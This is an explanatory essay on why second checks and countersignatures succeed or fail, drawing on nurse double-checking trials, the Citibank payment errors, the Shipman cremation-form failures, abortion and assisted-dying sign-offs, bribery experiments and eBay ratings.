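The older studies did not directly compare single checks with truly independent double-checks. Westbrook's team did so in March 2026 in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised simulation trial at two children's hospitals. Eighty-two nurses took part in 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses to a session. They gave drugs under both systems, in random order, using sets of drugs that contained planted errors. Across 640 chances to detect an error, independent double-checks caught 77.7% and single checks 66.3%.

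So independence helps, but less than one might hope. Lone nurses missed about 34% of the errors. If two nurses each missed that share independently, a pair would miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.49, almost exactly what Swain and Guttmann's handbook calls high dependence. The estimate is rough because it assumes that each nurse in a pair checked as well as a nurse working alone.

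The trial suggests that some nurses did not. Those with less than five years' experience had a 26% higher detection rate when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Sagan called this slackening social shirking, and the researchers measured it in people who were making a real effort to follow the rules. Independent double-checking did not clearly help these early-career nurses (67.0% of errors caught, against 73.0% alone, a difference that could be due to chance). Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% with double-checking.

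Westbrook's article for hospital managers describes the trial differently, reporting that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This shirking comparison concerns one nurse's own performance. The pairs still caught more errors than nurses checking alone, though a reader could easily take the article to mean that they caught fewer. A hospital deciding whether to keep double-checking needs the figure for the pair.

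The lower error rate with voluntary checks in Sydney may also be partly due to who was giving the drugs. Nurses with little experience asked for these checks more often, and in the trial's simulation, early-career nurses working alone caught more errors than experienced nurses did.

### Second readers and second doctors

Breast cancer screening allows a closer comparison of blind and primed checks, because in many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second may or may not know what the first decided. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared the two arrangements in the Dutch screening programme. They found that sensitivity, the share of cancers the programme finds among the women it screens, was higher when the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. This is evidence that hiding the first answer improves real checks as well as simulated ones.

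Screening suits independent checks unusually well. Both radiologists can see the whole image, reading it is their main task, and the second reading does not delay urgent treatment. A ward nurse has none of these advantages. Nurses in the 2026 trial overwhelmingly told Westbrook's team that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. A second reader will also sometimes raise a false alarm, and a healthy woman then has to come back for more tests.

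A check can also help without being blind. *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018) summarises a randomised trial in which emergency doctors regularly described their cases to a colleague, who commented on them. Adverse events fell, mainly because there were fewer near misses. This was a primed check, because the second doctor had heard the first one's account. But ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* notes that emergency patients usually have a single doctor, who must decide quickly on incomplete information. A colleague can suggest a diagnosis that the first doctor has not considered, whereas someone asked only whether a syringe holds three millilitres has much less to add.

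### Fewer checks, or better ones

Westbrook wants hospitals to let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile, and is part of a coalition working to remove mandatory double-checks. The strongest practical evidence for this comes from an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk drugs. Konwinski's team followed outcomes for 4,417 children over 40 months and, in Westbrook's account, found no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is reassuring about ordinary errors but is weaker evidence about rare catastrophic doses, which are the main reason for checking high-risk drugs and might not occur even once in 4,417 admissions under either system.

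ISMP also wants far fewer checks, but would keep independent ones for the most dangerous drugs and procedures. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both reject routine checking of nearly everything. In Britain, a five-year research programme began in January 2025 (Halligan, 2025). It aims to develop a safe way for one nurse to check medicines and to find out whether less double-checking saves money without increasing harm.

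### Citibank and the Revlon loan

A nurse who has been told the first nurse's answer can still read the label on the vial. Someone approving a bank payment often has only the screen filled in by the person who entered the payment, and may not realise what is missing from it.

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, whose loan it administered, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Some lenders refused to return their share, and Citibank sued. In his February 2021 decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan described what the bank's staff had done.

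Several lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Citibank had to pay them the interest due so far. Its loan software, Flexcube, had no straightforward way to do this, so staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan, which would trigger the interest payments. They tried to divert the principal to a "wash account", an internal account from which no money would leave the bank. This required entering the wash account in three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund".

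The bank required three people to approve such a payment, which it called "six-eye" review. The maker, who worked for an outside contractor in India, entered the wash account in the field labelled "principal" and left the other two fields unchanged. He believed this was enough to keep the principal inside the bank.

The checker, who worked for the same contractor, reviewed the maker's entries. He too believed that one field was enough, so the screen looked right to him. He then asked a senior Citibank manager in Delaware for final approval. The manager shared the belief and replied that the payment looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account. All three intended this, but the entries would send the principal to the lenders.

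Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with the option to continue or stop. But the warning did not show the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave the bank. The staff would have seen the same message if they had filled in every field correctly, so it could not alert them to the mistake.

The three approvers each compared the screen with the same wrong idea of how the software worked, so for this error their checks were not independent at all. A fourth approver with the same understanding would presumably have signed as well. An approver could have caught the error by checking the entries against Citibank's written instructions for Flexcube, which required all three fields to be set, or by noticing before release that some $900 million was about to leave the bank instead of $7.8 million.

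Staff discovered the mistake the next day, when they reviewed the payments they had sent. The manager at first reported it as a software fault. Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the roughly $500 million they still held, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2022.

### The $81 trillion credit

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, had mistakenly credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. An employee had entered the payment by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction before processing, also missed the error.

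A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error about 90 minutes after the bank had posted the credit. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Unlike the error in the Revlon payment, this one could be spotted without knowing the software. The sum was nearly three times the annual output of the United States, and almost anyone who read it would have questioned it, but the check still failed. It is unclear from the newspaper's account whether the checker saw the full figure and failed to take it in, or hardly looked at it.

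In both cases, the approvers looked at what someone had entered, while the people who found the mistake saw the payment's effects. Banks could show approvers some of those effects before they sign off, such as the total due to leave the bank and the balance that would remain. They could also have the checker type in the amount from the customer's instruction before seeing the maker's figure, so that the figure doesn't prime the checker and the check is closer to independent.

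Two failures at one bank are little evidence of how often such checks work, because the wrong payments that checkers send back never lead to court cases and seldom make the news. The *Financial Times* also reported that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, but nobody outside the bank can calculate the checkers' miss rate without knowing how many errors they stopped beforehand.

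## Doctors who countersign for one another

A doctor who confirmed a cremation form in England often relied only on a colleague's account of how the patient had died, whereas the approvers at Citibank could see the entries their colleague had made. The doctor's colleague usually chose who would confirm the form, and the two often signed each other's forms.

Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) in Hyde, near Manchester, relied on such signatures for years. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of murdering 15 patients. A public inquiry under the judge Dame Janet Smith then found that he had killed at least 215 over 24 years, usually by injecting a lethal dose of an opiate. Many of the victims' families chose cremation, which would destroy any morphine in the body but first required signatures from two more doctors. The Shipman Inquiry's *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths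 by Coroners* (2003) explains in detail why those signatures did not stop him.

### Form B, Form C and the medical referee

A family could bury a relative once one doctor had certified the cause of death and a registrar had recorded it. Cremation destroys evidence that an exhumation might recover, so regulations of 1903 added checks before a cremation. The doctor who had attended the patient completed Form B, giving the cause and circumstances of the death. A second doctor made a separate inquiry and completed Form C, the confirmatory certificate. A medical referee, a doctor acting for the crematorium, had to be satisfied with both forms before authorising the cremation. In 2003 the recommended fee was £45.50 for each form. The three doctors together received just under £100, paid from the dead person's estate.

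The Form C doctor needed five years' registration and could not be a relative of the dead person, or a relative or partner of the Form B doctor. The original plan was stricter, requiring someone in a prestigious public post with the standing to contradict a colleague. New regulations relaxed the qualifications in 1930, and after that a GP from a nearby practice could sign.

The first four of the eight questions on Form C were whether the doctor had seen the body, carefully examined the outside of it, performed a post-mortem, and seen and questioned the Form B doctor. The other four were about whether the doctor had questioned anyone else, such as a nurse, a relative or someone present at the death. The regulations did not require a "yes" to any of the eight. However, crematoria printed their own versions of the form, and all those the Shipman Inquiry saw required the doctor to have viewed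 the body, examined it and spoken to the Form B doctor. Some crematoria also required the doctor to have spoken to at least one other person, but Dukinfield, which cremated most of Shipman's patients, did not.

This local difference mattered because looking at a body may reveal bruises or bedsores but will not distinguish a heart attack from a stroke. Smith concluded that even the most thorough external examination of Shipman's victims would have given no cause for suspicion. A doctor who spoke to nobody else therefore already knew Shipman's account of the cause of death and had no other evidence to check it against. The Form C doctor was like the tax firm in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which has to work from whatever record of expenses the customer brings in.

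### How Shipman got his signatures

Shipman usually visited a colleague at their surgery and gave a full, persuasive account of the patient's illness and death. If he had the medical records with him, he didn't offer them and the colleague didn't ask for them. The colleague later went to the funeral director's premises, looked at the body and signed. Form B was often waiting there, so the colleague might not read it until after making up their mind.

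Ian Morgan, a GP and crematorium medical referee, told Smith that asking another general practice for the records would imply suspicion. At the hospice where he was medical director, staff left the records out for every Form C doctor, so looking at them was unremarkable.

Some of Shipman's forms contained enough evidence to expose him. In December 1988 he wrote that a patient named Ethel Bennett had died of bronchopneumonia at about four in the afternoon, after an hour in a coma. On the same form he wrote that a neighbour had heard her moving about at three. People seldom die of bronchopneumonia without first being seriously ill for a couple of days. Dr Peter Bennett signed Form C, and Smith found that he should have refused.

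In other cases, a telephone call would have been enough to cast doubt on Shipman's account. He stated that the warden of a sheltered housing scheme was present when Maureen Ward died, supposedly of cancer that had spread to the brain. The warden was not there, and had seen Ward out that day, apparently well. When Eileen Crompton died in a residential home in January 1997, Shipman named the matron as a witness. The home's deputy manager could have told the Form C doctor, Susan Booth, that Crompton died immediately after an injection that Shipman had said would "kill or cure" her.

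Only one Form C doctor, Peter Bennett, reported ever telling Shipman that he would not sign. This was a month before Ethel Bennett's death. Shipman had certified that Walter Tingle died of a coronary thrombosis after collapsing in front of him, and Bennett said that such a sudden death should go to the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths. Shipman was displeased and replied that he had already spoken to the coroner, who was happy for him to certify the death. Bennett then signed. The coroner's office kept no record of such conversations, so nobody can establish whether this one took place. Smith thought that Bennett, a senior GP whom Shipman did not intimidate, may have been reluctant to challenge him again so soon over Ethel Bennett's death.

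Younger colleagues found it even harder to question Shipman. Rajesh Patel remarked, half-jokingly, on how many of Shipman's patients died and how often Shipman was present. Shipman rebuked him, saying that younger doctors sent elderly patients to hospital because they were not prepared to look after them properly at home.

A single refusal might have achieved little, because Shipman could have taken the form to a less exacting doctor or come back claiming the coroner's approval. Smith therefore doubted that better decisions on the worst individual forms would have led to his detection, though she thought that regular objections should have attracted notice. The regulations let the first signer choose the second, and choose another after a refusal, without anyone else hearing about it.

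Betty Hinchliffe, the medical referee at Dukinfield, was no better placed to check Shipman's account, because she worked mainly from the two forms and both repeated what he had said. She authorised the cremation of 176 of his patients, 107 of whom he had killed. In The Shipman Inquiry's *The Police Investigation of March 1998* (2003), Smith concludes that if detectives had interviewed Hinchliffe, she would have assured them that his forms were always satisfactory.

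### The charge of reciprocal signing

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, charged six of the Hyde GPs with serious professional misconduct. At the hearing in late 2004, its counsel, Nigel Grundy, said that the six and Shipman had an arrangement to countersign each other's cremation forms, as Dyer reported in *Six GPs who signed cremation forms for Shipman face GMC*.

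Smith's findings support part of this. She found that two doctors or two practices often arranged to sign each other's Forms C, and that the doctors were often friends as well as colleagues. From August 1993, Shipman took nearly all his forms to the five doctors of the Brooke Practice, opposite his surgery. Three of them asked him to sign theirs, while the other two went elsewhere. Five of the six accused had worked at the Brooke Practice. The sixth, Stephen Farrar, had left his practice in Hyde in 1991, before Shipman began using the Brooke doctors.

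Some of the countersigning was reciprocal, which gave doctors a reason to sign for a colleague whose signature they would need later. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the failure of the check. The two Brooke doctors who did not use Shipman to countersign their own forms kept signing for him, and nothing in Smith's findings suggests that they examined his forms more closely. Misplaced trust and a lack of independent information would probably have been enough by themselves to make the check fail.

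Smith also described a pressure that did not depend on doctors exchanging favours. A doctor who examined a colleague's cases closely might lose the next form, and its fee, to someone less conscientious. For a GP, the sums were small. Jeremy Dirckze signed ten forms for Shipman in each of 1995, 1996 and 1997, which would have earned him £455 a year at the 2003 rate. In hospitals, a small pool of doctors often took turns completing Form C, and the income could be significant.

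The table combines the Shipman Inquiry's findings on the six with the outcomes of their GMC hearings.

| Doctor | Forms C signed for Shipman | Patients he had killed | Smith's main criticisms | GMC outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Bennett | 33 | 15 | Should have refused one form | Cleared, 2004 |
| Rajesh Patel | 29 | 22 | Signed one form without careful reading | Cleared, 2004 |
| Susan Booth | 41 | 29 | Should not have signed two forms; missed clusters of deaths in Shipman's presence | Cleared, 2005 |
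| Jeremy Dirckze | 44 | 25 | Should have refused one form; missed a pattern of patients dying alone soon after a visit | Cleared, 2005 |
| Stephen Farrar | 23 | 9 | Should have refused one form; missed unusual features of five other deaths | Cleared, 2005 |
| Alastair MacGillivray | 44 | 25 | Should have refused two forms; missed a pattern of patients dying alone | Cleared, 2005 |
| Total | 214 | 125 | | |

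Press reports of the hearings give conflicting totals. One *British Medical Journal* report said that six doctors had signed 240 forms, 124 of them for patients Shipman had unlawfully killed. Another gave the same number of killings but said that four doctors had signed 214 forms. Smith's figures for the individual doctors show that all six together signed 214 forms, 125 of them for victims. Dyer's *Seven doctors to face GMC over Shipman inquiry findings* also gives 214 and 125, while The Independent gives 214 and 124. The four doctors whose cases continued into 2005 had signed 152 forms, 88 of them for patients Shipman had killed.

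### The defence of normal practice

The GMC dismissed the case against Bennett and Patel for insufficient evidence, according to The Irish Times' *Doctors cleared over Shipman serial deaths*. The panel that cleared the other four in 2005 had no doubt that Shipman's spoken account would have been "totally convincing". It also heard that doctors in England, and particularly in Hyde, did not generally make further inquiries before countersigning.

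The Shipman Inquiry had judged some individual forms more severely, but it agreed about the general practice. Smith did not blame any of the Hyde doctors for failing to question relatives, because doctors almost everywhere failed to do so unless the local form required it. Most had received no training in the task. Some regarded it as form-filling. Most thought that if they were checking anything, it was for an honest mistake in diagnosis, and it had not occurred to them that they were policing a colleague.

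Having followed normal practice is a persuasive defence against a charge of misconduct, but it also makes the control look worse. Smith examined the work of eleven Hyde doctors, including four she did not criticise and one, Linda Reynolds, whom she praised. Between them they signed about 280 forms, about 160 of them for patients Shipman had killed. If they were following normal practice, it could not detect the crime that Form C was meant to prevent.

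By 1935, officials had reports that some Form C doctors questioned nobody but the Form B doctor, and that a few did not even do that. In 1960 an official of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body, claimed that criminals were deterred because an independent doctor questioned relatives and nurses in every case, but many of its members questioned neither. A government committee under Norman Brodrick concluded in 1971 that Form C was valueless and that the Home Office could abolish it at once without risk. The BMA, whose members received the fees, opposed abolition, and the form survived.

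Brodrick's committee was right that the second signature was of little value, given how doctors then went about it. But about four years before Shipman began killing, the committee also thought the risk of secret homicide was negligible, so it saw no need to make the check work.

Smith thought a modest change could have made it work. Derek North, a GP in Hampshire, wrote to her that his local crematorium required doctors to question someone besides the Form B doctor, and that he and his partners had never signed without doing so. Doctors in areas with this rule nearly always complied, and they reported that relatives did not mind the call if they had been told to expect it. Smith concluded that the same rule at Dukinfield would either have deterred Shipman from killing so many patients or led to his detection sooner, saving a significant number of lives.

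No one can test this judgement about what would have happened. Some families believed Shipman completely and would only have repeated his explanation. But he often told the family one story and wrote another on Form B. In those cases, a single call could have uncovered a factual contradiction, such as a reported witness who was never there, and the caller would not have needed medical insight to notice it. Shipman might also have been more cautious if he had known the call was coming. At his first practice, in Todmorden, the doctor who signed nine of the ten surviving forms usually did question someone else, but ten forms are too few to show whether that restrained him.

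Questioning relatives would have had to be a rule. By the time Smith reported, the Hyde doctors accepted that it would in many cases have led them to refuse to sign, but none of them told her that they had started doing it.

### Why the neighbours became suspicious

Linda Reynolds joined the Brooke Practice in September 1996, after 19 years at a practice in nearby Reddish. Within months she noticed that she was signing Forms C more often than she had in Reddish. She also thought it odd that Shipman was so often present when a patient died, which is rare for a GP. Her new partners hardly ever signed for anyone except Shipman, so they had little to compare him with. When she raised her concerns with them in late 1997, they told her that he had many elderly patients and liked to visit unannounced when he was worried about them.

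In February 1998 a local funeral director, Deborah Bambroffe, told Booth that she was worried too. She had collected the bodies of many elderly women who were Shipman's patients. They had died at home, often apparently alone, sitting in a chair in their day clothes with no sign of illness. On 24 March, Reynolds reported the practice's concerns to the coroner, John Pollard.

Her main evidence was a comparison of numbers, which the Shipman Inquiry sets out in its report on the police investigation. In the previous three months, Shipman had signed 16 cremation forms, while her own practice, the Brooke Practice, had had 14 deaths of all kinds among its 9,500 patients. Shipman had about a third as many patients. Even if there had been no other deaths among them, their death rate would have been about 3.4 times that of her practice. The 16 did not include burials, most hospital deaths or any death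 that went to the coroner.

Reviewing the cases one by one had not raised the alarm, because each death had a believable explanation and only the series was abnormal. Reynolds signed 11 Forms C for Shipman and never refused one, though he had killed all 11 patients. Smith regarded her as conscientious and found no obvious inaccuracy, contradiction or medical implausibility in any of the 11 Forms B.

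The Brooke doctors had also made the series of deaths harder to see by sharing the forms roughly equally. Each doctor saw about a fifth of the cases, and different oddities stood out in each share. Booth's included many deaths at which Shipman was present. In Dirckze's and MacGillivray's, patients kept dying alone, often shortly after he had visited. A rota divides the work fairly and stops the first signer from always choosing the same colleague, but somebody has to put the results together. The practice apparently did not extract the figures until the day before Reynolds went to the coroner.

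Even then, the doctors kept signing. Dirckze signed for one victim, Ada Warburton, a few days after the partners met to discuss their fears. Patel signed for another, Martha Marley, two days after Reynolds's report. He believed the police would look into the death and that he should carry on as usual to avoid alerting Shipman.

The police investigation returned to individual cases. The detective inspector in charge did not understand why the death rates mattered, and did not mention them to Alan Banks, the health authority doctor who examined 14 patients' records for him. Banks, who knew and respected Shipman, checked the records for a list of suspicious features, found that not every death had all of them, and decided that there was no pattern. Yet 13 of the 14 patients were women, and Shipman had been present around the time of death in ten cases.

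Two victims' bodies were still available for post-mortem when Reynolds spoke to the inspector, but the inspector did not pursue this. Smith thought the coroner, if properly informed, would probably have ordered tests that would have detected morphine. The police closed the investigation on 17 April, and Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest in September.

Counting deaths also has limits. The many deaths that Shipman certified were recorded among a very large total, divided between several registers, and Smith was satisfied that no local registrar could have noticed an excess. She also found that clusters of deaths certified by one doctor are fairly common. A GP who looks after a nursing home, for example, will have a high death rate for innocent reasons. A high count can justify a closer look, but someone must then obtain evidence that the doctor under suspicion did not supply.

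### From Form C to the medical examiner

Reform took more than twenty years. Scotland acted first. It has had no separate cremation forms since 2015, as Pulse's *Am I eligible to sign a cremation form?* notes, and official reviewers check a random sample of death certificates instead. In England and Wales, a new confirmatory certificate, Cremation 5, replaced Form C in 2009, and doctors still received a fee for it. Emergency legislation suspended the certificate in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the government abolished it in 2022.

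Ministers had long planned a different second signer, the medical examiner. In *GPs face heightened scrutiny on cause of death*, Kenny described proposals for this examiner to scrutinise the certificates that other doctors completed, and for paid cremation forms to end. The scheme became law across England and Wales on 9 September 2024. A medical examiner must now scrutinise every death that a coroner does not investigate, whether followed by burial or cremation.

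The examiner is a senior doctor, trained for the role, who took no part in the patient's care. The attending doctor proposes a cause of death. The examiner then reviews the medical records, discusses the case with that doctor if necessary, and gives the family a chance to ask questions or raise concerns, often through a call from a trained officer. The registrar can record the death only after the examiner has agreed to the certificate or a coroner has dealt with the case.

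The examiner's sign-off is still a second signature, but it differs from Form C in nearly every respect that mattered in Hyde. The examiner has evidence from outside the certifying doctor's account. The case goes to an examiner's office, so the certifying doctor cannot choose who signs. The examiner receives a salary, so they don't lose a fee by objecting. An examiner who objects can refer the death directly to the coroner.

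Two of Shipman's methods could still cause trouble. He made false entries in medical records, which could mislead an examiner who relied on them, and he was very good at reassuring families. A more dependable gain may come from one office seeing most of the deaths a doctor certifies, provided the office counts them and compares doctors.

Doctors who kill are so rare that a few years without a known case will not show whether medical examiners deter murder. More informative measures would be how often examiners change a proposed cause of death or call in the coroner, and how often later investigation proves them right. Those figures would show whether examiners exercise judgement, which nobody could tell from a completed Form C.

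### Abortion forms signed in advance

Under the Abortion Act 1967, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, two doctors must each form an opinion in good faith that a woman's case meets one of the legal grounds. One doctor is enough in an emergency. Neither has to examine the woman, and a doctor may rely on information that nurses and other colleagues have gathered. The second doctor can therefore make a genuine decision from good notes without meeting the patient.

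In early 2012 the health secretary ordered unannounced inspections after reports that doctors were signing the forms in bulk. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, visited 249 abortion providers and found evidence of pre-signing at 14 of them, all in the National Health Service. A doctor had signed blank forms, and a colleague later filled in the details of a woman the first doctor might know nothing about. The inspectors found no evidence that women had received poor care as a result.

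Pre-signing removes the second judgement more completely than anything the doctors did in Hyde, because a doctor who signs a blank form has no case yet to refuse. A GP who believed Shipman's account had at least heard it and could have doubted it.

Women had come to no harm where one of the two signatures was a formality, so critics of the rule could argue that the second signature might add nothing elsewhere either. In 2007, a House of Commons committee had similarly found no good evidence that the two-doctor requirement protected women or doctors in the first three months of pregnancy, and it was concerned that the requirement could cause delay.

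Nearly all abortions take place on the ground that continuing the pregnancy would involve a greater risk to the woman's physical or mental health than ending it. Because an early abortion generally carries less medical risk than childbirth, the second doctor will agree almost every time, whether or not they review the case carefully.

But some supporters value the rule as a way of sharing responsibility rather than catching mistakes. For them, it expresses Parliament's view that abortion is a serious matter for which two doctors should answer. The rule has also given doctors some legal protection. Good outcomes for patients do not settle whether the rule succeeds in sharing responsibility. Pre-signing defeats this purpose too, since a doctor can hardly take responsibility for a decision without knowing that anyone has made it.

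The rule remains in force in Great Britain. Under 2014 government guidance for England and Wales, a signature given before the doctor has considered any information about the woman does not comply with the Act. The guidance also recommends, as good practice, that at least one of the two doctors see her. In June 2025 the House of Commons voted to stop the prosecution of women for ending their own pregnancies, but the amendment did not change the two-doctor rule. Northern Ireland has separate law. Since 2020 it has required only one health professional's certificate up to 12 weeks, and two from 12 to 24 weeks.

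### Second doctors in assisted dying

Dutch law allows a doctor to end a patient's life at the patient's request if the doctor meets several conditions. One is to consult at least one independent doctor, who must see the patient and give a written opinion on whether the case meets the legal criteria. This check has an advantage over Form C because the patient is still alive and can contradict the first doctor.

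The first doctor must obtain the consultant's opinion but may go ahead against it, so the consultation is not strictly a second signature. A sceptical consultant can still influence the decision, because a doctor who went ahead anyway would have to justify doing so to one of the regional review committees, which examine every reported case after the death.

The review committees' published code covers the kind of relationship Shipman had with his neighbours. The consultant should not be a relative, subordinate or practice partner of the first doctor, and should not have treated the patient. The committees also warn against two doctors regularly acting as each other's consultants, because this can compromise their independence or at least appear to. Knowing each other professionally does not disqualify them, and a stricter rule might leave a doctor in a small town with nobody to ask.

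Through a programme called SCEN, the Dutch medical association has largely removed the first doctor's choice of consultant. SCEN trains doctors to give these opinions and organises them in regional rotas. A doctor who needs a consultant contacts the service and normally gets whoever is on duty. The law does not require doctors to use SCEN, but the great majority do. Two doctors may still meet again with their roles reversed, but they can no longer easily arrange it.

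Doctors in a trained pool may share the calling doctor's view of a borderline case, even if they are independent of that doctor and a rota assigns them. They have attended the same courses, and they have all volunteered for work that some doctors refuse on principle.

In Canada, a doctor or nurse practitioner may not provide medical assistance in dying until a second doctor or nurse practitioner has confirmed in writing that the patient meets all the criteria. The Criminal Code requires the two to be independent. Neither may be the other's mentor or supervisor, and neither may knowingly stand to benefit financially from the death, apart from the standard payment for the service. Neither may know or believe that they are connected to the other, or to the patient, in a way that would affect their objectivity.

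The Canadian definition covers authority and money more explicitly than the old cremation rules did, but it doesn't specifically ban two practitioners from regularly confirming each other's cases. Such an arrangement breaches the rule only if they believe it affects their objectivity. The Hyde doctors could have sincerely passed that test, since most of them had never thought of their signature as a check on Shipman.

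## Why approvers sign without reading, and experiments that changed it

Most of the doctors who countersigned for Shipman trusted him. But a second signer may sign without reading even if they don't particularly trust the first. Reading takes time on every submission, while signing without reading gets the signer in trouble only if the submission was defective and someone later traces the mistake to them. A small model shows when signers are better off not reading, and what would have to change to make reading worthwhile.

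### The costs of reading and refusing

Suppose the second signer spends c in time and effort to read a submission, and a share q of submissions is defective. If the signer misses a defect, someone traces it to them with probability d, and they lose L in penalties or reputation. A signer who never reads can therefore expect to lose qdL per submission.

A signer who reads pays c every time. On finding a defect, they refuse to sign. This costs them r immediately, in delay and argument, and F later, because the first signer stops doing them favours. If each favour is worth v, and the next round counts δ times as much as this one, the lost favours are worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to F = δv/(1 − δ). The weight δ can stand for impatience or for the chance that the two will still be working together next time. Reading costs c + q(r + F) on average, so signing unread is cheaper when:

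qdL < c + q(r + F)

For example, let c = 10, q = 0.01, d = 0.012, L = 100,000, r = 50, v = 20 and δ = 0.95. The lost favours are then worth 380. Signing unread costs 12 per submission and reading costs 14.3, so a signer who cares only about these costs will not read. If refusing cost nothing, reading would cost 10 and the signer would read. The lost favours change the signer's decision even though only one submission in a hundred would call for a refusal.

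A signer who already knows about a defect would lose 430 by refusing and an expected dL, or 1,200, by signing, so this signer still refuses. Each favour would have to be worth about 61, instead of 20, before knowingly signing became the better choice. With these numbers, two colleagues could sign each other's work unread for years without either knowingly approving a defect.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

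| Assumption | Cost of signing unread | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 12 | 14.3 |
| Refusing costs nothing | 12 | 10 |
| Reading costs 7 instead of 10 | 12 | 11.3 |
| Chance of tracing a missed defect is 2% instead of 1.2% | 20 | 14.3 |
| 2% of submissions are defective instead of 1% | 24 | 18.6 |
| Reader catches only half of the defects | 12 | 18.2 |

The formula and every row of the table except the last apply to a reader who catches every defect. A reader who misses some spends time reading and still risks the penalty. Even if refusing to sign had no downside, reading would be worthwhile in this illustration only for someone who caught more than five defects in six. The nurses who checked alone in Westbrook's 2026 trial caught about two in three.

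The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which may matter more than anything in it. Unease equivalent to just 2.3 units would be enough to make a signer read. L covers only the signer's own losses, though many signers care more about the patient or customer. The model also omits skimming, which falls between reading and signing blind. A first signer may be grateful for a refusal that prevents a serious mistake, in which case F is zero or even negative. The share of defects may also change, because first signers can become careless or bolder once they realise nobody reads their work.

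### Two officials with a veto

The four-eyes principle is a popular safeguard against bribery because, in theory, a briber would have to corrupt two people instead of one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each round, a participant playing a briber could offer up to 12 units to another playing an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then decide whether to return the favour. Returning it cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a charity. The same people stayed together for ten rounds, so an official who returned favours could hope for more bribes.

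When one official decided alone, 25% of possible deals succeeded. In other groups, two officials had to agree to the deal. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they had not agreed after that, the deal failed. If both officials had decided independently, and each had been as corruptible as a lone official, at most 25% of deals would have succeeded. Instead, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it.

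Many officials could have vetoed the deal but let it through. When officials initially disagreed about returning the favour, the deal still went through 73% of the time if each received the full bribe and 53% of the time if they split it. Over half of the statements in their messages were arguments for a strategy that would bring in more money over the remaining rounds, and only about 12% mentioned the harm to others.

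Schikora's design separates the effect of deciding together from the effect of splitting the bribe. When each official in a pair received the full bribe, their individual rewards were the same as a lone official's, so the rise from 25% to 47% comes from deciding together. Splitting the bribe seems to have reduced corruption slightly, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.082). Every pair had some contact, so the design cannot separate the effect of seeing a colleague's choice from the effect of discussing it. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student paper by Horten (2018), compared pairs of bribe-takers with and without communication and found no significant effect, which hints that talking may not be the main cause.

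A bigger obstacle to applying the result to second signatures is that both officials received money from the briber, whereas a second signer who is there to prevent fraud should have no share in the proceeds. The experiment is good evidence that a second signer adds little protection if the briber can pay both signers and they decide together. It did not test a second signer whom the briber could not pay.

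Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, placed the second person on the briber's side instead, as a company does when two managers must approve a payment. The second person made no difference when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The two experiments put the control in different places, so their results are compatible, but together they rule out any simple claim that the four-eyes principle deters or encourages bribery.

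### Two-way ratings on eBay

Favours between colleagues are hard to observe because they seldom leave a record. The online marketplace eBay recorded something similar. Until spring 2007, the buyer and seller in each sale could publicly rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared as soon as someone submitted it. A buyer who gave a negative rating was in much the same position as a second signer who refuses to sign, because the rating helped other people but the seller could retaliate with a negative rating.

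In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined some 700,000 sales in seven countries and found that sellers often waited to see the buyer's rating before giving their own. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had gone second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating did so a median of 0.8 days after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with three days after a positive one.

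Open retaliation accounted for less than 1.2% of the cases in which both sides left a rating, but the threat could silence many more buyers than were retaliated against. Two-thirds of users with any ratings had a perfect record, yet Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. Similarly, an organisation with hardly any quarrels over refusals cannot assume that its second signers feel free to refuse, because they may have learned not to.

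Traders were also more likely to leave a rating if the other side had left one, so any reform that stopped retaliation might leave eBay with fewer ratings. The researchers, who were advising eBay, compared two reforms in a laboratory market with 192 students in Cologne. Buyers paid first, and sellers then chose how much of the full quality to deliver. One group of markets used the old open ratings. In a second, buyer and seller rated each other without seeing the other's rating. A third kept the old ratings but added a detailed rating that only buyers gave and that sellers could not see before rating the buyer.

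Traders using the old ratings achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding the detailed rating increased the gains by 27%. Blind ratings increased them by 16%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Blind ratings also reduced the share of sellers who left a rating from about 60% to 34%, as the researchers had feared.

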